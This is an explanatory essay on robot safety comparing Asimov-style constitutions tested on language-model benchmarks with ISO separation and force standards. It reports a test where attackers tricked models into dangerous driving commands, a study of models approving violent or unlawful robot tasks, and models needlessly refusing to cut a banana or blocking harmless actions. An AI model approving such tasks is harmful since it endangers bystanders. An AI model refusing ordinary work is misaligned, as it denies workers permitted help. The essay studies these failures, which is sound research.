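
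The questions based on hospital reports are the closest to workplace safety, and the laws had mixed results on them. With the laws, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 87.6 per cent, compared with 89.7 without rules, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 92.0 per cent, compared with 90.6. People had labelled only 163 instructions in this part of the evaluation set, so differences of one or two points amount to only a few answers. Both models scored higher with a short generated constitution, at 94.7 and 93.2 per cent respectively.

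Another test used seven driving situations in which attackers had tricked a model into issuing a dangerous command, such as ignoring a stop sign. A separate model, instructed in how to reason and resist tricks, then checked each command. When it was also given Asimov's four laws, including the one about humanity, it was right 71.4 per cent of the time. Without the laws, it was right every time. It was also right every time with a version of the four laws that had been through five rounds of amendment. Seven situations are too few to show that the original laws made the model worse, but there was no evidence that it needed them.

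The researchers also had a model judge instructions live during a video call, using a generated constitution. When someone's hand lay on a chopping board, the model correctly blocked an instruction to use a knife there. It allowed cutting a banana in one trial but blocked it in another, citing a rule about fragile items. In the earlier egg case, it blocked the cut because it classified the egg as a living thing.

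*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* treats the refusal over the banana as a failure of common sense, but the one over the egg as a moral question on which people disagree. Asimov's laws wouldn't have caused either refusal, since they don't protect fruit or eggs. Designers of a workshop robot face the same trade-off, because a rule about fragile items may save a glass gauge but also stop the robot from carrying thin gaskets the assemblers need.

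### Verdicts on science fiction

SciFi-Benchmark gives the laws their most impressive lead over a model without rules. Sermanet and colleagues had a language model recall decisions by robots and other AI systems in 824 works, mostly fiction, and invent alternatives. They evaluated 264 possible answers to 51 questions, and three people labelled them. The main results cover the 189 answers on which everyone agreed:

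| Constitution or source | Normal | Good and bad inverted |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine did in the original work | 21.2% | – |
| None | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| "Do what's best for humanity" | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Asimov's three laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |

The comparison with no rules is uneven for the same reason as before, but the comparison with the single sentence is fair because Sermanet and colleagues asked the same question about both. The laws do no better than the single sentence in the normal test but much better when good and bad are inverted, presumably because a ban on injuring people is less open to interpretation than a goal of doing what is best.

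These questions are also easier than those that would come up in a workshop, because nearly everyone objects to a computer that launches nuclear missiles, while people may disagree about a robot that makes a worker flinch. The model may have learned the stories during training, and one of the six works behind the evaluation questions was Asimov's "Runaround". Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that three labellers are too few and that the model may have misremembered plots.

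### Tests of newer models

The first ASIMOV results are for models now several generations old. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested the leading models of September 2025 on a new version, ASIMOV-2.0. On written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the type of likely injury 92.3 per cent of the time on average. They were worse at judging whether an action would remove, reduce or increase the risk, for which the best score was 74 per cent.

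All the models were less accurate at recognising risks in video than in written scenarios. Accuracy fell by 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1, 40 per cent for GPT-5 and less for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models also had to identify the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented an injury, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by about three-quarters of a second on average. In that time, an arm moving at one metre a second travels 75 centimetres, more than the half-metre gap in the simple workshop rule.

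ASIMOV-2.0 also tests rules that are much more specific than Asimov's. The model receives an image and the limits of a particular robot, for example that each arm can lift 10 kilograms and that anything from 10 to 20 kilograms needs both arms. It then has to point to objects the robot can safely lift. The models broke the rules in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. These limits contain no vague words like "harm", so clear wording evidently isn't enough. The model must also estimate from the picture how much a box weighs and whether it will twist out of the gripper.

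Jindal and colleagues found that models did better when they had more time to reason, and that training on examples of such reasoning helped further. But smaller, faster models generally did worse than large ones. A moving robot needs fast answers, so its designers may have to choose between speed and better judgment.

Some failures don't depend on subtle estimates. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, by Andrew Hundt and co-authors, found that language models accepted dangerous, violent and unlawful tasks for robots, including taking away people's mobility aids. The models were responding to written tasks, so the study doesn't show what a complete robot would do. Even so, one wrong approval can lead a robot to hurt someone if no other safeguard stops it.

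Google DeepMind released its latest robot models on 30 July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model that directs a robot refuses unsafe requests, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when uncertain. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the directing model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. It also reports that the model did better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people.

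This is closer to what a workshop needs than a verdict on a written scenario, though the company is reporting on its own product. But the model's documentation, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids users to rely on the robot models for safety-critical work, including in places where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. A workshop where a robot carries castings past people is such a place.

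### From a correct verdict to a safe movement

Suppose the planner proposes to put a casting on the left-hand bench, and the model correctly finds that this violates none of the three laws. A worker then reaches for a spanner and puts his hand where the casting is about to land. The model checked only the planner's description of the action, which didn't include the hand. It would have to check the movement again while it was happening, and answer before the casting came down.

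The robot may also fail to do what the model approved. In AutoRT, robots running a simple scripted program succeeded in 21 per cent of their attempts to pick things up. Those running RT-2, a model that turns images and instructions directly into movements, succeeded in 4.7 per cent. Many of these failures were probably harmless, such as closing the gripper on empty air, but a robot that fails to lift a heavy casting may drop it. Even if the model approves "lift the casting" under its constitution, the constitution doesn't control how firmly the gripper holds the casting.

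*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots that run on AI models, describes written safety tests as useful but limited. It adds that restarting a simulation after each trial doesn't show that a robot can recover from a mistake. Restarting puts a dropped casting back on the bench, so the trial doesn't test what the robot would do if the casting were still on the workshop floor, where someone could trip over it.

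Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, argue that testing whether models follow rules and answer yes-or-no questions correctly doesn't adequately show whether they understand hazards and make safe decisions. Their benchmark therefore includes 540 tasks that unfold over time, as well as 1,092 that start from a single scene.

A high benchmark score can also look better than it is. Suppose the workshop robot proposes 200 actions a day, one of them dangerous, and the model misjudges 15 per cent of both safe and dangerous actions, which is roughly the laws' overall error rate on the first ASIMOV benchmark. The model would block about 30 harmless actions a day and approve a dangerous one about once a week. The assemblers would soon ask the supervisor to switch the model off because of the refusals.

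A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes. But if a robot faced one dangerous case each working day, 250 days a year, even one error in 1,000 would let through a dangerous action about every four years. To confirm an error rate that low, an inspector would need thousands of realistic dangerous cases, many more than the labelled questions in any of these benchmarks.

*ARC* (2026) raises a related problem: it considers ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient. The benchmark evaluates a model under test conditions, but it doesn't certify the whole machine or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The paper is promoting its own system for doing both, but the gap is real. Two workshops could use the same model with the same constitution, and only one might have a gripper that drops its load when the power fails.

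### What the defender of the laws gains

Language models now give defenders of the three laws a good answer to the objection that nobody can turn English rules into a program. A model can apply the laws to a mopped hallway or an unattended stove without anyone listing those hazards in advance, and its judgments usually match people's. It also doesn't seem to freeze whenever an action carries a tiny risk, as a robot that strictly followed the laws' order of priority would.

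Both advantages come from the model's loose reading of the laws, in which it fills in what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable. An inspector would therefore need the human labels as well as the laws, and would be testing whether the model's judgments match those of the people who supplied the labels.

The evidence supports using a constitution as an additional check, ideally in a separate model that an attacker can't easily reach. If the check failed, the stop button and the limits on the arm would still work.

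Asimov's wording in particular is harder to defend. When someone inverts the model's idea of good and bad, his laws work better than the instruction to do what is best for humanity, but the more specific constitutions work better than both. Based on the normal scores, the workshop's designers would have no reason to expect more injuries if they replaced all three laws with "Do no harm".

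## How safety is specified for shared workspaces today

Engineers who put robots among people start from the duties of manufacturers and employers, not from Asimov's laws. They use those duties to derive limits on what the machine does, such as how close a moving arm may come to a person.

### Duties for people

*Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) explains why the working group behind the British principles of 2010 objected to Asimov's laws. The group argued that a robot can't know all the ways a person might come to harm, and can't understand every order when people themselves get instructions wrong. Its main complaint was that the laws treat robots as if they were people. The group thought any law should apply to the humans who design and use robots, because a robot is a tool and can't answer for what it does.

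The group's five principles therefore apply to people:

1. Nobody should design a robot whose only or main purpose is to hurt or kill people, unless national security requires it.
2. Responsibility lies with people rather than with robots, and people should design and run robots so that they stay within the law, including the law on privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should use processes that assure their safety and security.
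4. Robots are manufactured artefacts, and nobody should design them to deceive and exploit vulnerable users.
5. People should be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

If the workshop robot ran over the visitor's foot, the fifth principle would help her find out whom to approach first. Boden and colleagues suggest a register like the one Britain keeps for cars. The group also limited self-protection more than Asimov did. It deleted a phrase that would have let owners build "self defence" into a robot, so the workshop's owner could fit an alarm against thieves but not a taser. The fourth principle has also influenced a standard. Bryson (2016) notes in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that a British guide to the ethical design of robots lists deception as a hazard.

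In 2009, Robin Murphy and David Woods had already proposed three alternative laws:

1. A human may not deploy a robot unless the people and the robot, as a working system, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and complies with the other two laws.

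The third law in "Beyond Asimov: The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics" requires a robot to transfer control smoothly, which Asimov's laws don't mention. If a workshop robot loses its radio link while carrying a casting, it should put the casting down somewhere safe, stop, and show the supervisor what state it is in before she takes over. It shouldn't wait in the aisle for a command that can't arrive.

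According to Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots treated Asimov's laws as directed at designers, producers and operators, because nobody can convert the laws into machine code.

### Why the machine needs rules as well

Two of Murphy and Woods's three laws still describe what a robot must do, which seems hard to avoid. When a robot carries castings past an assembler while the supervisor is on the phone, no responsible human is deciding whether it brakes, so someone has to make that decision beforehand and build it into the machine.

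Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, argues that if humans are responsible and robots aren't, a firm that replaces a person with a robot loses a responsible agent. An apprentice carrying the castings would notice a wobbling stack and could be blamed for ignoring it. When the robot takes over his job, the firm has to give the duty of checking the stack to somebody else, perhaps the designer who chooses the sensors or the assembler who builds the stack.

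The argument about duties shows that Asimov's laws assign responsibility to the wrong party, but robots may still need rules. A firm could accept all five British principles and still not know how close a robot's arm may come to someone's hand.

### Risk assessment and the two ISO documents

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets safety requirements for industrial robots mainly in ISO 10218. Part 1 applies to the manufacturer and Part 2 to the integrator, the firm that builds the robot into a particular workplace. The 2025 edition of Part 2 is 223 pages long, compared with 61 words for Asimov's laws.

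The integrator begins with a risk assessment. She lists the hazards, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and estimates the severity and probability of each. She then reduces the risks and repeats the assessment until the residual risk is acceptable. ISO 10218 takes this method from ISO 12100, a general standard for machinery.

The order of the measures matters. If the arm could pin an assembler's hand against a bench, the integrator should first change the design, for instance by rounding the gripper's edges or moving the delivery point. She then adds protective devices, such as a scanner that stops the arm. She relies on warnings last, because they work only if people read and remember them.

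*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions. The new Part 2 requires the integrator to tell users the system's response times, stopping distances and contact limits, which gives the supervisor part of what she needs to train the assemblers. It also requires an assessment of cyber threats and measures against unauthorised access to the controls.

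The second document, ISO/TS 15066, is a technical specification for robots that work close to people. ISO (2016) issued it as a supplement to the 2011 edition, and Hartmann and colleagues found that Part 2 has now absorbed it. The formula for the separation distance is in a normative annex, so anyone who claims to comply with the standard must use it. The limits on contact force and pressure are in an informative annex, which offers guidance, but the main text refers to those limits and requires integrators to measure the contact.

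ISO's catalogue still lists the older specification as published but due for revision. DIN's *Collaborative Safety* shows that a project to replace part of it with new data on contact began in June 2025. A designer starting today would normally work from the 2025 edition.

### Stopping, slowing and limiting force

The standards describe four ways to protect people who share a space with a robot. In one of them, hand guiding, a person moves the arm directly. The other three suit a robot that moves by itself.

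With a monitored stop, the robot halts before a person enters its area and stays still while they are there. Its motors may stay powered, but a safety system checks that the robot doesn't move. This suits tasks where an assembler only occasionally needs to reach into the robot's loading area.

Speed and separation monitoring lets a robot keep moving near a person as long as it can stop before reaching her. The robot has to slow down as she gets closer.

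Power and force limiting is the only one of these methods that allows a moving robot to touch a person, according to A3's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*. The robot has to keep the force and pressure below a limit for the part of the body it might hit. The German accident insurers' research institute did much of the early work on these limits, according to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*. The 2025 edition lists values for 29 body regions, based on pain thresholds.

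*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains how a limit on force becomes a limit on speed. If flesh behaves like a spring of stiffness *k*, then a contact that reaches the maximum force *F* stores energy *F*²/2*k*. Setting this equal to the energy of the collision gives

*v* = *F* / √(*μk*), where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ.

Here *m*ᵣ is the effective mass of the moving robot and *m*ₕ that of the body part. In an illustrative case, the force limit is 200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20-kilogram load, and the stiffness is 50,000 newtons per metre. If the robot has an effective mass of 9 kilograms and the hand and forearm have an effective mass of 1 kilogram, *μ* is 0.9 kilograms and the robot arm may move at up to 0.94 metres a second.

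That calculation assumes the hand can recoil. If a bench behind the hand stops it from recoiling, *μ* rises to the robot's full 9 kilograms and the permitted speed falls to 0.30 metres a second. The motors might also keep pushing after the impact. The standard therefore gives separate limits for a blow and for clamping, and the integrator has to work out where each could happen.

### Working out the separation distance

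For speed and separation monitoring, the designers need a protective separation distance, *S*ₚ. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

*S*ₚ = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*ᵣ

Suppose the workshop robot's base is parked and its arm is moving towards an assembler at 1 metre a second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react to her and 0.3 seconds to brake.

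| Term | What it allows for | Workshop value |
|---|---|---|
| *S*ₕ | The person's movement until the robot has stopped | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s = 0.64 m |
| *S*ᵣ | The robot's movement before it brakes | 1 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.10 m |
| *S*ₛ | The robot's movement while it brakes | 0.15 m |
| *C* | A reach into the area before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m |
| *Z*_d + *Z*ᵣ | Errors in locating the person and the robot | 0.10 m |
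| *S*ₚ | Total | 1.19 m |

The walking speed of 1.6 metres a second comes from another standard, ISO 13855. The 0.4 seconds of walking have to cover both the robot's reaction time and its braking time, as *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) shows in its version of the formula. An engineer who counted only the reaction time would get a separation distance of 0.71 metres, and the arm could still be moving when the assembler walked into it.

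The half-metre rule suggested at the beginning for the workshop is therefore much too short for this arm. If the brakes slow the arm equally hard at every speed, the required distance in metres at speed *v* is

*S*ₚ = 0.46 + 0.58*v* + 0.15*v*².

| Speed of the arm | Required distance |
|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1.19 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.79 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.61 m |
| 0.07 m/s | 0.50 m |

Half a metre would be enough only if the arm moved no faster than about 7 centimetres a second. Even an arm that has almost stopped needs 0.46 metres of separation, because the formula still allows for the person's movement during the reaction time, her reach and measurement errors.

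A robot can also use the calculation in reverse, measuring its distance from the person and using that to limit its speed. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a simpler version with two zones around the robot. The robot stops when the person is inside the protective zone and moves at full speed when the person is outside the warning zone. Between those two boundaries, its speed rises linearly with distance. If the zones ended at 1.19 and 2.19 metres, the robot would move at half speed when the assembler was 1.69 metres away.

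The result is only as accurate as the numbers used to calculate it. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* assumed that people moved at no more than 0.8 metres a second, because the working area was small. The same assumption would shorten the workshop's distance to 0.87 metres, but someone running at 3 metres a second would need 1.75 metres.

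The standard formula can also cause unnecessary stops. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, attribute these to monitoring systems usually assuming that people keep moving at a constant speed. They propose that the robot also account for a person's acceleration. An assembler slowing down to stop at her bench would then interrupt the robot less often.

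### The separation rule against the First Law

The two rules do very differently on the four demands for a safety specification:

| Demand | First Law | Separation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable terms | "Injure" and "harm" have no units | Metres, seconds and metres per second |
| Cover for foreseeable situations | Every kind of harm, without naming any | A person close to a moving robot |
| Possible to satisfy | Every available action may carry some risk | The robot can slow down or stop |
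| Testable by others | An inspector has to judge what counts as harm and what the robot could have prevented | An inspector can time the stop and measure the distance |

The First Law does better than the separation rule only on coverage, and that broader coverage makes it worse on the other three criteria. The separation rule doesn't cover dropped castings, sharp edges or unexpected restarts, so the standard needs further requirements for them. Those requirements make up much of the standard's length.

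An inspector can test the separation rule by moving a dummy towards the arm and recording when the arm stops. But the formula must use the longest times that could occur, not averages. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that the standards for safety controls require validated execution times and take hardware faults into account. If the reaction time rose from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds whenever the computer was busy, the required distance would grow by 0.52 metres, and a test run when the computer wasn't busy might miss the increase.

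The standards also set the kind of threshold that the First Law lacks. A committee fixed a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, accepting that a separation distance based on it might not protect someone who runs. People can disagree with that choice, but the number is published and the committee can change it.

Safety engineers also limit how often the protective equipment may fail. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a conventional emergency stop with a calculated rate of 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is one dangerous failure in about 68,000 years. The figure covers only the stop circuit, so it doesn't show that 1.19 metres is far enough or that the scanner has a clear view.

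### What the standards leave out

The example robot falls partly outside ISO 10218. According to ISO's description (2025), Part 2 excludes hazards from the mobility of robots on mobile platforms, so the standard covers the arm but not the robot's movement on its wheels. ISO has a separate working draft for industrial mobile robots. Part 2 also excludes hazards that arise when the public or non-working adults have access, which leaves out the visitor, and it doesn't apply to household robots.

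Semantic hazards, such as the open bottle of solvent, are a more basic gap because neither the separation formula nor the contact limits depend on what the robot is carrying. ISO excludes inherently dangerous loads, such as acids and molten metal, from Part 2, so the integrator has to address them under other rules.

Guertler, Amin and colleagues (2022), in *Principles to support safe design of collaborative robotic systems*, reviewed the standards and the research, and interviewed people who make, install and use these robots. They found that the standards focused on physical risks and gave little consideration to psychological ones such as mental strain. Their review predates the 2025 edition, but a limit on force still doesn't measure whether a robot keeps startling the assembler who works beside it.

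Learned behaviour makes safety hard to assess because the integrator assesses the robot when she installs it. If the robot later learns a faster route that passes behind an assembler, her assessment may no longer describe it. Freezing the software would keep the assessment valid for longer but prevent the robot from improving.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation addresses some of these gaps by law. It replaces a directive of 2006 and becomes fully applicable in 2027. Mahler explains that it binds manufacturers, not robots, and sets general safety requirements that technical standards then fill in. Some of its requirements go beyond physical contact:

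- Manufacturers must consider psychological stress as well as physical injury.
- Autonomous mobile machinery must stay within a defined zone or be able to detect obstacles, and a human supervisor must be able to stop it remotely.
- A machine whose behaviour evolves must not exceed its defined task and movement space.
- An independent body must assess machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and go on evolving.

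The regulation also requires a smart robot to "respond to people adequately and appropriately", which is close to Murphy and Woods's second law and almost as hard to test. Mahler points out that the limit on tasks and movement raises practical questions, since users often decide what a robot does and where. If the supervisor adds a third bench, somebody has to determine whether the robot's task is still the one the manufacturer assessed.

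### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Most machines become safer when someone cuts their power. An arm with good brakes stops, and an ordinary wheeled robot stays where it is. A two-legged robot falls over, possibly onto the person who cut the power. Existing safety methods assume a machine that is safe without power, but a balancing robot has to keep working to remain safe. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the fail-passive gap.

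The researchers examined the problem with a Unitree G1, a small humanoid that moved cubes in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. A light curtain monitored the open side. If someone broke the beam, a safety controller wirelessly signalled the robot to stop, and the robot's balancing software had to stop it while keeping it upright. The researchers could assess the light curtain and safety controller by established methods, but not the balancing software.

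A harder stop isn't always better for a walking robot, because braking too sharply may make it fall. If the stop signal arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to complete the step before it can stand still. One such robot took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop after receiving the signal.

Ding and colleagues put the worst total response time at about 1.1 seconds, including normal wireless delay. If the delay reached 192 milliseconds, the limit at which the system stops the robot, the total would be about 1.27 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 2.04 metres in that time, which is more than the shorter side of the cell. That distance doesn't include any movement by the robot.

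The researchers interrupted communication in 12 trials, and the robot came to a balanced standstill each time. This is encouraging, but 12 trials are too few to rule out occasional falls. The researchers don't claim to have certified the whole system.

The workshop robot's stop button was valuable because it worked regardless of what the robot calculated. A balancing robot depends on complicated software even to stop. Designers can keep people out of the area where it might fall, or give it a wider base so that it can't topple, but both reduce the advantage of using a human-shaped machine in a human workplace.

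ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, whether on legs or wheels. By June 2026 it had reached the committee draft stage. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, which sells robot components and takes part in the working group. That timetable would put publication around the middle of 2028. A parallel European project started in January 2026.

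### Humanoids at work and missing accident data

Firms were already using self-balancing robots at industrial facilities when ISO 25785-1 was proposed, according to the proposal. In August 2026, Ding and colleagues listed Agility's Digit, robots from Figure and Apptronik's Apollo among recent industrial pilots, but gave no figures for how many robots were working or how close people came to them. The distance matters because moving boxes behind a fence provides little evidence of how safe a humanoid would be among people at assembly benches.

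Accident data could show whether existing protection is good enough, but only if they included both the number of injuries and the hours people spent near the robots. If one firm reports four injuries in a million hours and another reports two in 100,000, the second has fewer injuries but five times the injury rate. Nobody seems to have published such a rate for humanoids in shared workspaces.

Injury counts can be misleading. Guertler and colleagues report that firms often confuse ordinary industrial robots with those meant for work alongside people, and sometimes convert one type to do the other's job without suitable protection. If an accident report lists the machine only as a "robot", readers therefore can't tell which protective method failed, or whether there was one. Near misses may not appear at all, although an arm that stops a centimetre from someone's face is good evidence that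 a safety distance is wrong.

A small fleet's injury-free record is weak evidence that its robots are safe. If nobody has been seriously injured in *N* hours, and such injuries occur independently at a constant rate, the true rate is below about 3/*N* with 95 per cent confidence. To show that the rate is below one in a million hours, a firm would need three million hours without a serious injury. A hundred robots, each working near people for 2,000 hours a year, would take 15 years to accumulate those hours, and a major change to their software might make the earlier hours less relevant.

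### A layer of rules above the certified controls

A robot constitution might be suitable for some of the remaining gaps. It could work like the extra obstacle detector that Ding and colleagues fitted to their humanoid. The detector can stop the robot, but they hadn't established its reliability, so they left it out of their safety argument. The light curtain had to provide enough protection without it.

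In the workshop, the designers would likewise assess the speed, separation and force limits as if the language model that checks tasks didn't exist. The workers would then still have the protection of those limits if the model missed a danger, and a mistaken refusal would mean a missed delivery.

The model's check would fill part of the gap for semantic hazards. A rule such as "don't approach people from behind" might reduce mental strain, but designers could achieve much the same with fixed routes and lower speeds, which are easier to test. A written rule would do little about learned behaviour if the model interpreting it also changed with every update, and it couldn't stop a humanoid from falling over.

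Unlike Asimov's laws, the rule layer could make the robot decline a task but could not raise a speed limit or shorten a separation distance, even to save someone. Suppose a worker is about to step under a descending press, and the robot could reach him only by moving at twice its permitted speed. The First Law's inaction clause would require it to try. The certified controls must block that move, because the same command could come from a model that had misclassified a coat as a worker, and the arm might then hit a real worker standing nearby.
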